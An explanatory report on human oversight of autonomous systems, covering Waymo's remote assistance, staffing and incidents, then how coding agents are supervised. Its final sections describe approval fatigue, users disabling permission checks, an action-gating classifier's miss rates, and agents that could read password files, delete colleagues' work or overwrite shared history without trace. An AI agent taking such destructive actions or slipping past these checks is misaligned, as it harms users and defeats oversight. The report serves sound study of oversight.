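Markey asked how long it takes from a car's request until a person starts to deal with it, and from the person's input until the car acts, but the figures from most companies cover only the signal's travel time. Waymo notes in its letter that latency excludes the time to assign, review and answer a request, and describes the average for the whole cycle only as "a matter of seconds". None of the companies' letters gives a worst case for that cycle, most of which is probably spent on queueing, understanding the request and deciding how to respond.

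According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Waymo doesn't ask its agents to watch that many cars at once, which nobody could do. About half of the agents work in the Philippines.

The ratio is a poor measure of how much help the cars need. Waymo's fleet was driving over four million miles and giving over 400,000 rides a week, so each hour of an agent's shift corresponded to about 340 miles and 34 rides. If an answer takes 30 seconds and agents do nothing else, each could answer 120 questions an hour, or between three and four per ride. The real capacity must be lower, because some of the 70 deal with collisions and the police instead. But the same staffing would be compatible with either one question per ride or one per hundred rides.

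### How far a car travels before an answer arrives

At 25 mph (40 km/h), a car travels 5.6 metres during a half-second signal round trip, which Waymo gives as typical for staff in the Philippines. If the agent then needs five seconds to understand the picture and decide, the car travels another 56 metres. The five seconds are an assumption, consistent with Waymo's "matter of seconds".

| Speed | 0.3 s (Waymo's US round trip) | 0.5 s (Waymo's Philippine round trip) | 1 s (May Mobility's worst case, both ways) | 5 s of human thought |
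|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mph | 0.3 m | 0.4 m | 0.9 m | 4.5 m |
| 10 mph | 1.3 m | 2.2 m | 4.5 m | 22 m |
| 25 mph | 3.4 m | 5.6 m | 11 m | 56 m |
| 65 mph | 8.7 m | 15 m | 29 m | 145 m |

A car braking hard, at 7 m/s², can stop from 25 mph in about nine metres, long before the agent has worked out what is in the picture. Markey's office correctly objects that Waymo's links to the Philippines are two-thirds slower than its American ones, but moving every agent to the United States would only shorten a 5.5-second response to 5.3 seconds. Faster connections matter much more for remote driving than for answering questions.

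Remote staff can't prevent a collision with someone who steps into the road, and Waymo agrees that its cars' requests to them are not meant for avoiding collisions. In January 2026 one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB, the car had been travelling at 17 mph and braked by itself. The child reported minor injuries. A remote agent in Michigan became involved only after the collision, phoning the emergency services and later directing the car out of the lane to the kerb.

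Remote staff can prevent bad decisions by a car that has already stopped or is crawling. They can keep it from driving into a closed road or an accident scene, or help it choose a safe way round a lorry that is unloading. Time to harm is long in these cases because a stationary car can usually wait. But the answer can still go out of date. A child walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 7.5 metres in five seconds, enough to get from the pavement to the front of the car. The car therefore has to make the final check itself, even if the agent's advice was good when they gave it.

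### The school bus in Austin

Just before eight in the morning on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students. It flashed its red lights and extended its two stop arms. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop for these signals and stay stopped. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account, based partly on video, of what happened next.

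An empty Waymo car coming from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car behind followed, and nobody crashed.

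This was about as easy a case as remote assistance gets. The car had recognised that it was unsure, it had stopped, the weather was clear, and waiting another minute would have harmed nobody. Detection and timing both worked, and only the correctness of the answer, c in the formula for remaining risk, failed. The NTSB has not yet explained why the agent said "No". Four drivers had passed the bus by then, which may have made it look as if the signals were off, but this is a guess.

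Two of the Senate report's five main findings criticise Waymo's use of overseas staff and its acceptance of foreign driving licences. On the bus, Markey's office asks whether the agent had a US licence and whether a slow connection had delayed the pictures, but it does not mention that the agent was in Michigan, which is in the NTSB account it cites. Waymo's policy of accepting foreign licences applies to its overseas staff, and the Michigan connection is the faster of Waymo's two. A delay of 150 milliseconds could hardly have mattered anyway, because the car had been standing there while several others drove past.

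The best-documented wrong answer came from an agent in Michigan, and Markey's office thinks the work should be done in the United States. But one mistake doesn't show that agents in the Philippines are as accurate as those in the United States. They may be less familiar with American school buses, for instance, and Waymo has not published error rates for either group.

Waymo's cars had also passed school buses because of a software fault unrelated to wrong answers from remote staff. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), attributes this to a software release from the previous autumn. A car that had stopped for a bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this and no collisions. It finished updating all 3,067 affected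 cars on 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the incident on East Oltorf Street.

NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars in November 2026 because most of the incidents it had identified came after the update, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

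NHTSA has not yet established what caused the later incidents, so nobody outside Waymo can say how many began with a wrong answer from a person. NTSB has not determined a probable cause either. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, estimated that NTSB's final report would take 12 to 24 months.

Better-trained agents would help, but Waymo could also change how the car uses their answers. An agent who wrongly says that the bus's signals are on makes the car wait for a minute, while one who wrongly says that they are off may send it towards a child. A car that has stopped for what looks like a loading bus could stay there until the bus folds in its stop arm, and ask for help only if the bus doesn't move for several minutes. Waymo could also require a second agent to confirm a "No". If each agent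 is wrong 1% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong once in 10,000 cases. In practice they would see the same misleading picture, so the improvement would be smaller.

### Are the staff doing safety-critical work?

According to Markey's office, all seven companies said that their vehicles can drive safely without remote help and would ignore dangerous advice. All except Tesla also said that their remote staff only advise and that the car stays responsible for driving safely. Koopman disagrees and thinks that staff who answer a car's questions are doing part of the driver's job.

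The companies' best argument is that their vehicles don't depend on the staff to avoid a crash, because the sensors and brakes keep working whatever the agent says. Waymo's recall report says that even in the earlier school-bus incidents, the cars could detect and avoid pedestrians as they drove past. Treating the car as the driver also rules out the worst design, in which a car at 40 mph relies on someone in an office to notice a cyclist. If the agent were the driver, a company might be tempted to use that design, even though the agent's response couldn't arrive in time.

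Waymo also points to an independent audit. In 2025 TÜV SÜD, a certification organisation, spent several days at one of Waymo's remote-assistance sites and confirmed that the company followed the industry's best-practice guide. Auditors looked at training and at whether the work fitted the guide's definition of remote assistance. But a consortium of self-driving vehicle companies wrote the guide, with Aurora in a leading role. The guide states that remote assistance "cannot perform safety critical functions", and an audit that applies this definition can't show whether it is right.

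In *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, Koopman separates noticing danger from making decisions on request. A supervisor must watch and intervene even without a request from the car. Someone in the role he calls "Decide & Approve" has no duty to watch, but is responsible for answering each request with care. Deciding whether a traffic light is red, or whether a stopped vehicle is a school bus, is part of driving, and Koopman sees no reason to stop treating it as safety work when a person does it from an office.

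Waymo would reply that its cars sometimes ask for more context even when they could confidently proceed. Koopman makes the good point that the person who replied played a part in the result if a different reply would have changed what the car did, and that the car had no reason to ask if no reply could have changed it. In Austin, the car had stopped, and it moved off after the agent said "No".

Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a similar case that happened before the school bus one. In January 2024, a Waymo car drove through a red light after a remote operator gave it a wrong command. A moped rider who had a green light fell and slid, apparently in reaction to the car, though no injuries were reported.

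The companies' assurances cover two kinds of failure: a missing answer, and an answer that would send the car into something it can detect. They don't cover a wrong answer about a fact the car can't establish for itself. A car that detects a cyclist in a suggested path can reject the path. But if it can't tell whether a bus's signals are on and asks an agent, it has little basis for rejecting a "No". The road past the bus may well be clear, in which case a check for obstacles will find nothing wrong. Koopman is therefore right about this kind of question, even if the companies are right that an agent's mistake will seldom lead directly to a crash.

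Koopman's other objection is that a car must detect that it needs help before anyone can give it. His example is a robotaxi run by the company Cruise in San Francisco. After hitting a pedestrian, the car misclassified the crash and began to pull over with the pedestrian trapped underneath, without waiting for its remote staff. The software fault in Waymo's recall report is a milder example. A car that has calculated that it should get out of a bus's way registers no uncertainty, so it doesn't request help and no agent can correct it.

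On legal responsibility the two sides are closer than they sound. Koopman does not want to put the blame on individual agents, who may have had too little information or time. His preferred rule is that the manufacturer answers for any negligent driving by its system, including when the system accepts bad advice. That is compatible with the claim that the car stays responsible, provided that "the car" means a company that someone can sue. He also wants agents to hold licences for the vehicles they help, and companies to keep records of who gave each answer. (State rules on this vary.)

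Companies could settle much of the factual dispute by publishing how often their staff are wrong. Waymo already measures its agents' correctness and speed in handling each request, and it suspends an agent's certification immediately after a mistake. Small error rates matter at Waymo's scale. If one ride in four led to an answer from a person, 400,000 rides a week would produce 100,000 answers, and 100 of them would be wrong even if agents were right 99.9% of the time. Most of those errors would probably cause nothing worse than a detour, but the total does not show how many concern a red light or a school bus.

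## Robotaxis: what happens when help comes too late

Remote staff can help a robotaxi only if it sends a request in time and can safely wait for the reply. When the reply takes minutes, or the car doesn't detect the problem, the outcome depends on the car's fallback. A fallback that is safe on a quiet street can be dangerous on a freeway.

### How a driverless car gives up a trip

Suppose one of a robotaxi's forward cameras fails on a city street. The car must first detect the failure, for instance by comparing the camera's data with the radar's, and then determine what it can still do safely. With one camera missing, it may be able to drive slowly to the next side street, but if the steering has failed, it can only brake in its lane. Engineers call this response a "minimal risk manoeuvre" because it brings the car to a "minimal risk condition". Once stopped, the car switches on its hazard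 lights and alerts the remote staff, who clear it to continue or send a crew to fetch it.

Stopping in the lane is quick and demands little of a damaged car, but it leaves an obstacle in the road. Pulling over avoids this, but the car has to keep driving, and perhaps change lanes, just after something has gone wrong. An obstacle is more dangerous in faster traffic. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 7 m/s², needs about 26 metres to stop from 25 mph (40 km/h) and 104 metres from 65 mph (105 km/h). On a freeway, a driver who comes over a hill or out from behind a lorry may not see a stationary car from that far away.

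"Stop and ask" is therefore a good rule only where standing still does little harm:

| Situation | Danger if the car stands still | Safer fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet street | Other drivers have to go round it | Stop and ask |
| Junction with dark signals | It blocks crossing traffic, including fire engines | Ask before entering, or clear the junction first |
| Freeway lane | A driver behind hits it at speed | Slow down and leave by the shoulder or next exit |
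| Railway crossing | A train hits it | Clear the tracks, then ask |
| Possible person under the car | Little, compared with moving | Stay still and call for help |

On fast roads, stopping and driving on can both be dangerous. In May 2026 Waymo filed a recall report with NHTSA (2026) because its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road. Driving on could take the car into the water, but it could be hit from behind if it stopped suddenly.

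The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, wants SAE International to set a minimum standard for the minimal risk condition that a Level 4 car must reach. According to Smith, a car belongs at Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for remote assistance. If it simply pauses in a live lane, in a way a human driver would not, it is arguably at Level 3. This test is reasonable but needs a time limit, because human drivers also pause in live lanes. A car that gets its answer within three seconds at a junction where the traffic lights are out has behaved much like a human driver, but one still waiting after two minutes is effectively a broken-down car in the middle of the road.

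### The Cruise crash

In the Cruise crash that Koopman cites, in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped on top of her. It sent its remote staff a crash alert but began to pull over before they could respond, and dragged her about 20 feet (six metres) before it shut itself down.

Even at walking pace, a car covers six metres in about four seconds. A remote agent who opened the alert at once would probably still have been working out what the pictures showed, so a button to interrupt the manoeuvre would have done little good. The car would have had to wait for a person's permission before moving, which makes the person a gate in Baum and Laux's terms.

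Pulling over is usually a good fallback after a minor collision because it clears the road. But it relies on the car's software classifying the collision correctly, and a person under the car may be outside the sensors' view. Waiting does little harm by comparison, since a stopped car blocks a lane for some minutes, as cars with human drivers also do after crashes.

Waiting for remote staff would not have been enough on its own. Koopman imagines that the car had waited and an agent in Arizona had then told it to pull over, ignoring signs that it was dragging someone. The pedestrian would have suffered the same injuries. Before allowing the car to move, the agent needs to see under it or hear from someone at the scene. If neither is possible, the safest choice is to leave the car where it is until the emergency services arrive.

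### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's trouble with freeway roadworks was also mainly a failure to recognise danger. Its filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both.

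Waymo took its cars off freeways, recalled 3,871 of them and began returning them to freeways on 25 June with new software. The update made the cars better at recognizing construction zones, gave those zones higher priority and made a car slow down if it might be in one. Waymo also let remote staff do more once a car had entered a zone. Slowing down was probably the more useful change, because it gives workers more time to get out of the way and reduces the distance the car travels before remote staff can respond.

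Despite the changes, Waymo counted eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Stephen Rivers, 2026). On 6 November, Waymo updated the software again to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars entered coned-off lanes, according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

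California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It cited two incidents. Three cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars holding back traffic on Interstate 280. An officer had to swerve in front of that car to slow it down. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates the Burlingame incident to 5 November, but KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* places it in the week of the order, so the Burlingame cars may be the same three that entered closed lanes after the second update.

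The DMV's statement on the order describes "recurring incursions" into zones where construction workers, vehicles and equipment were present, and calls Waymo's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard". To return to freeways, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations in their operating domain, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The department's public explanation covers only the cars' behaviour, not remote staff, so it is unclear whether any of the cars requested help. But a car that doesn't detect the cones won't request help, so a faster or larger remote team would not have kept it out of the zone.

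Waymo also suspended freeway trips in its other markets. It said the construction-zone incidents on Route 101 were largely isolated and had caused no collisions or injuries. Waymo runs over half a million trips a week, so the rate of incidents was low, and it reports far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have. But a good average record is weak evidence about this hazard, because most trips never pass a construction closure. The better argument for the ban is that cars kept entering closed lanes after Waymo had twice changed the software to prevent it. Each entry put people on foot in front of a car that might not have detected that it was in a construction zone.

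### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost power. Traffic signals went dark along major roads, and police had to direct traffic. This time Waymo's cars generally detected the problem, and many of them stopped and sent requests for help.

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes it also asks a remote agent to confirm that it may proceed. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages. During a larger outage, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog developed. Some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back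 to depots in waves.

The total amount of work was probably manageable. If all 7,000 crossings had produced a request and each had taken an agent 30 seconds, that would have been 58 hours of work, or 50 minutes for the roughly 70 agents Waymo had on duty at any time two months later. There were presumably far fewer requests, since Waymo says its cars request help only occasionally. The delays therefore probably came from many requests arriving at about the same time, or from questions that took much longer than usual to answer. It is hard to tell how much each contributed because Waymo has published neither the number of requests nor the length of the delays.

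Smith also noticed that some robotaxis in images of the blackout were blocking others. A car that an agent has cleared to proceed still can't move if another robotaxi is in its way. Staff then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if their software treats each request separately. Smith suspects that companies in the industry also have poor systems for sorting and reassigning requests when there are too many, which could make delays much longer than the staff shortage alone would.

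Smith considered two other explanations before Waymo published its account. The power cut might have disrupted the wireless network, or the cars might have rejected every suggestion from their remote staff. Waymo's account of a backlog supports the staffing explanation, but it doesn't rule out that the others contributed.

### Why ordinary staffing formulas fail

A blackout violates the Erlang C formula's assumption of a steady flow of independent requests, because it causes many cars to send the same request.

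If 300 requests that each need 30 seconds of an agent's time arrive at random over an hour, they keep an average of 2.5 agents busy. Eight agents would be plenty, since fewer than one car in 200 would have to wait at all, according to the Erlang C queueing formula. If all 300 requests arrive at the same moment, the eight agents can handle only eight at a time, and the last cars wait 18 and a half minutes.

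With 70 agents, the first 70 cars get an agent at once, the next 70 after 30 seconds, and so on. The last 20 wait two minutes for an agent and another 30 seconds for the answer. The average wait for an agent is 50 seconds, but 90 cars wait at least a minute and a half.

| Agents on duty | Longest wait for an agent, 300 requests at once |
|---|---|
| 8 | 18.5 minutes |
| 70 | 2 minutes |
| 100 | 1 minute |
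| 150 | 30 seconds |
| 300 | None |

These figures are for a queue that only gets shorter. In a real blackout, waiting cars obstruct junctions, which creates new situations where other cars need help. An agent may also need more than 30 seconds to interpret a crowded junction where a police officer is waving cars through. If the average rises to a minute, the last cars wait four minutes with 70 agents.

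Unlike a large call centre, a large robotaxi company gains little protection from its size. If a company doubles its fleet in a city and a blackout makes the same proportion of cars request help at once, the number of requests doubles, and the company needs twice as many agents to keep the longest wait the same.

### A model for requests that arrive in batches

Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2020), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, worked out how to staff a remote support centre when requests arrive in batches. These batches come mainly from a single car. When the car approaches something it can't handle, a computer simulates many ways the next few moments could go, and remote workers each choose or draw a path for one of these scenes. By the time the car gets there, it has a collection of human answers to choose from. Several people can also work on the same scene to reduce mistakes.

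This method, called look-ahead assistance, avoids some of the delay of remote help because people answer before the car needs to act, but it needs many people at once. Larger batches cover more possible futures, including unlikely ones, so the safest version of the system has the most uneven workload.

In the model, n sets the scale of a batch, and the centre has c · n agents. The task is to choose c. Let Q be the number of tasks already in the system when a new batch of B tasks arrives. Daw and colleagues consider two targets for a small probability ε:

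P(Q ≥ c · n) ≤ ε

P(Q + B > c · n) ≤ ε

The first target requires that an agent is nearly always free to start on at least part of the batch, and the second requires that enough agents are nearly always free to start on all of it at once. The two targets are equivalent when requests arrive one at a time. They differ greatly in the blackout illustration, where 70 idle agents can start on 70 of the 300 requests while the other 230 wait.

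To calculate these probabilities, Daw and colleagues prove that the queue behaves more and more like water in a reservoir as the batches grow. Each request adds a sudden quantity of work, as a storm fills a reservoir, and the agents then drain it. With unlimited agents and an initially empty system, the limit is:

Q(t) / n → Σ Mᵢ · Ḡ(t − Aᵢ)

Aᵢ is the time at which batch i arrived, Mᵢ is its size relative to n, and Ḡ(x) is the chance that a task remains unfinished x seconds after it arrived. The sum runs over all batches so far. For example, if 300 tasks arrive together and their durations follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 seconds, about 110 are unfinished after 30 seconds and about 41 after a minute. With a limited number of agents, the number of unfinished tasks falls more slowly whenever there are more tasks than agents.

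The result is useful because it separates variation in task length, which averages out in a large batch, from variation in when batches arrive, which does not average out however large the batches are. Suppose, in the unlimited-agent model, that tasks keep ten agents busy on average. The standard deviation of the number of busy agents is about 3 if tasks arrive one at a time and about 16 if they arrive in batches of 50, although the total work is the same. Staffing for the average plus a few spare people therefore works when tasks arrive singly but regularly fails when they arrive in batches of this size.

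Daw and colleagues warn that the bell curve can be a poor approximation when requests are infrequent and agents answer quickly. It may be least accurate for rare overloads, which staffing is supposed to prevent. They therefore developed a numerical method that calculates the staffing level from the model itself.

They applied the model to public data, including Waymo's and Cruise's 2018 reports to California on how often their test cars' self-driving systems disengaged, a national travel survey, and taxi statistics from New York and Los Angeles. They concluded that remote support already needed substantially fewer people than putting a safety driver in every car, even though one request can occupy many agents. They also found that batches strongly affected the centre's performance.

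The comparison supports remote assistance as a way to save labour in ordinary driving, but it is weaker evidence about emergencies because the data describe everyday travel. During a city-wide blackout, many cars may request help within the same few minutes, and with look-ahead assistance each request would itself be a batch. Daw and colleagues mention the possibility of such "batches of batches". Putting a safety driver in every car would be expensive, but each car would have its own person to answer its question, even if 300 cars needed help at once.

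### Remedies and their costs

Sending fewer confirmation requests is the cheapest remedy. With 70 agents, halving the 300 requests cuts the longest wait from two minutes to one, and cutting them to 70 removes the queue. But the cars must then decide for themselves in cases where they used to request confirmation. If they decide wrongly in 1% of the 230 cases that no longer reach a person, two or three cars will enter a junction at the wrong moment. Their sensors should still prevent most collisions, but a driver or cyclist may have to brake or swerve.

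Some of the checks may be worth keeping because cars also have to follow police hand signals. In November 2026 Waymo recalled its cars to improve how they respond to people directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes the collision behind the recall, in which a car was following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Officers are most likely to direct traffic at junctions where the traffic lights are out, so a car that has become more decisive at these junctions also needs to be good at reading hand signals.

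Waymo could instead have its cars request help less often when the queue is long. Under the ask-or-act rule, the longer the expected wait, the higher the chance of error must be before asking is worthwhile. A car with data on the current wait could request help with a mildly doubtful crossing on a normal day and handle it alone during a blackout, while still requesting help with the hardest cases. This works only if the car can reliably identify the hard cases, and it may not be able to on a night when everything looks unusual.

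Reserve staff keep a person involved in decisions but are expensive. Cutting the longest wait from two minutes to 30 seconds takes 80 more agents at all times. Covering 80 posts around the clock with people who work 40 hours a week takes 336 employees, before holidays and sickness. Most would have little to do until the next emergency and would get little practice. A company could train its customer-support staff to help with road questions, but stranded passengers also call customer support during a blackout.

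Sending cars information about outages can prevent many requests for help. Waymo said after the blackout that it was sending its cars more information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This scales much better than staffing, because one message can reach every car in the area. If 300 cars are waiting at 60 junctions, staff could also answer once per junction instead of once per car, so 70 agents could start on all 60 questions immediately. But a wrong message would mislead every car that received it, whereas an agent's mistake usually affects one. Each car would therefore still have to check for crossing traffic and for a signal that has come back on.

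A narrower operating domain avoids the problem by keeping cars out of places where they can't cope or safely wait for help. NHTSA notes that Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps to keep cars away from flooding while it worked on a permanent fix. Waymo also stopped offering freeway trips to keep cars out of closed freeway lanes. Passengers' journeys take longer as a result, and cars rerouted onto city streets encounter more pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo still tests on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, who can correct a car much sooner than remote staff can, provided they keep watching the road.

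A narrower domain helps less when conditions change around cars that are already driving. California approved rules in April 2026 that let emergency officials send a company an electronic order to clear or avoid an area. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that the company must direct its cars to do so within two minutes. Such an order could have kept more cars from driving into the blackout. But a car stuck at a dark junction may need a remote agent's help to leave, and in the illustration with 300 requests, the last cars would spend those two minutes waiting for an agent.

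## Software agents: approving, watching and interrupting

A software agent can usually stop mid-task without endangering anyone. If an agent repairing a website waits an hour for an answer, the repair is an hour late, whereas a car that stops on a freeway puts people at risk within seconds. The danger comes from single commands, which can delete a database or publish a password in less than a second, too fast for anyone to interrupt. A person or program therefore has to check such commands before they run, or the damage has to be reversible.

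### How a coding agent works

Most of the evidence concerns coding agents, which write and repair software. Suppose a developer asks one to fix a checkout page that charges some customers twice. The agent searches the project for the payment code, reads it, edits it and runs the tests. If a test fails, it reads the error message, changes the code and tries again. Each step is a "tool call", in which the AI model outputs a request and ordinary software carries it out. A person or an automatic check can intervene before the software carries out the request.

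Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A typical session had about four turns, and each turn averaged about ten actions. A turn is everything the agent does between a user's message and its next stop. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it, such as which commands to run. Messages from users who seemed expert at the task led to 12 actions on average, compared with five for novices. The users best able to judge the agent's actions therefore have more actions to judge per message.

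### Three ways to supervise it

When a developer must approve every action, the agent shows each command in a prompt and waits for an answer before running it. If the developer is away, the work is only delayed. But fixing a checkout page might take 20 prompts, nearly all of them for harmless commands.

The developer can instead let the agent act freely, watch its progress and interrupt it when something looks wrong. This works for errors that build up over many steps. If the agent starts to rewrite the wrong part of the program and the developer notices after ten minutes, only ten minutes of work are lost. But watching can't prevent the damage from a single destructive command, which finishes before the developer has read it.

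The developer's remaining option is to let the agent act freely within restricted permissions and review the result later. The developer puts it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that contains a copy of the project but has no connection to the internet or the customer database. The agent can work all night, and the developer reads the changes in the morning before they go into the real shop. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* points out that sandboxes need a lot of maintenance because every new capability has to be configured, and that a task which needs network access breaks the isolation.

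| Arrangement | If the supervisor is absent | Works well against | Works badly against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | The agent waits | One dangerous command, if the person reads it | Harm spread over many innocent-looking steps |
| Free action with interruption | The agent carries on | Slow drift in the wrong direction | One irreversible command |
| Restricted permissions with later review | The agent carries on within its limits | Any action outside the limits | Bad actions that the limits allow |

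### What users do in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) measured how people choose among these arrangements. The researchers analyzed whole sessions from Claude Code, but that is only one product, and people use it mainly for programming. They also analyzed 998,481 random tool calls from thousands of customers of Anthropic's public interface, through which other companies run their own agents, but they couldn't link those calls into sessions. To protect privacy, they had Claude classify the data and didn't read it themselves.

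New users of Claude Code, with fewer than 50 sessions, turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. On the public interface, a person was involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. Only 0.8% of all actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

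The figures for human involvement are upper bounds. When the researchers checked Claude's classifications, they found that it was nearly always right when it classified an action as having no human involvement, but it sometimes counted a person as involved when none was, for example because the agent was moderating a message somebody had written. Claude also couldn't tell real actions from tests, and several of the riskiest groups of actions looked like security tests.

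The 0.8% figure makes irreversible actions sound rarer than they are, because it is a share of actions, not of tasks. An agent that edits the same file 50 times adds 50 reversible actions to the total. If the figure applied to a Claude Code session with four turns of ten actions each, there would be about one irreversible action every three sessions. Most of these would be harmless, since most emails to customers are fine.

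### Do experienced users still supervise effectively?

Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but they approve fewer actions in advance and instead watch it and step in when needed. It therefore advises regulators not to require a person to approve every action. Such a rule would also make Anthropic's own product slower to use.

The rise in interruptions supports this conclusion, because someone who has stopped watching can't interrupt. But an interruption rate doesn't measure how many dangerous actions users stop. Users supplied missing technical context or a correction in only 32% of interruptions. In another 17%, they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% they already had enough help to continue alone. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct the agent in about 3% of turns.

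Part of the rise in interruptions may also come from how users stop a command: a new user can refuse it at the prompt, while a user with automatic approval has to interrupt. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Experienced users are also unusual. The study counted only people who had signed up since 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day, and people unhappy with the agent had presumably left long before.

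Anthropic also reports that interventions per session among its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. It treats both this fall and the rise in interruptions among experienced customers as good signs. Both readings are plausible, but if a rise and a fall can both be good signs, the number of interventions is a poor measure of safety. Judging safety requires knowing what share of dangerous actions supervisors catch. Anthropic measured this six months later, though for people who approve each action.

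### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve a long series of harmless requests tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Claude Code users accepted 93% of approval prompts according to Anthropic's earlier account of auto mode, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). A high acceptance rate doesn't by itself show that users have stopped reading, because if only one request in a hundred is bad, a perfect reviewer accepts 99%. More tellingly, the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. They seem willing to disagree when a request concerns something they care about and can follow.

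For a direct test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

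Developers working on their own projects have more to lose than the testers did, so they may catch more dangerous commands. Fatigue explains only part of the result, because even the testers who had seen few prompts missed five out of six dangerous commands. Showing people fewer prompts would help somewhat, but it would not make them reliable reviewers.

People do much better when they expect danger. In *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, Wauters (2026) analysed over 40,000 plays of a browser game in which the player approves or denies an agent's commands against the clock. The average player caught two thirds of the threats, but about a third of all commands were threats, and players knew to look for them. Only 21% caught every threat while blocking at most one in five safe commands, and 7% approved everything.

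Careful review of the finished code can miss harmful actions, because an agent's actions may leave no trace in the code. An agent could read a file of passwords or delete a colleague's work from a shared server and still deliver working code. For this reason, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) treats code review and action approval as separate tasks. Its survey covered 203 users of coding agents, according to CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026). Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely.

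According to Anthropic's August figures, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. A company that relies on approval prompts for safety may therefore have developers who no longer see them.

### Letting software approve the actions

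In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans. Claude can read and search files without approval. It can also edit files inside the project without approval, because the developer can review and undo those edits. A second AI model, the classifier, checks other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, before they run. The classifier sees the user's messages and Claude's actions but not Claude's explanations, so Claude can't persuade it to make a bad decision. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system asks a person to decide.

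In Anthropic's first published tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones, though the second figure comes from only 52 real cases. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. A request to clean up a proposed change, for example, doesn't give the agent permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic conceded that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who read every approval prompt carefully.

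The August experiment suggests that few people do. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six of the 116 that auto mode missed, or 5%, so they would have been of little use as a second check on it.

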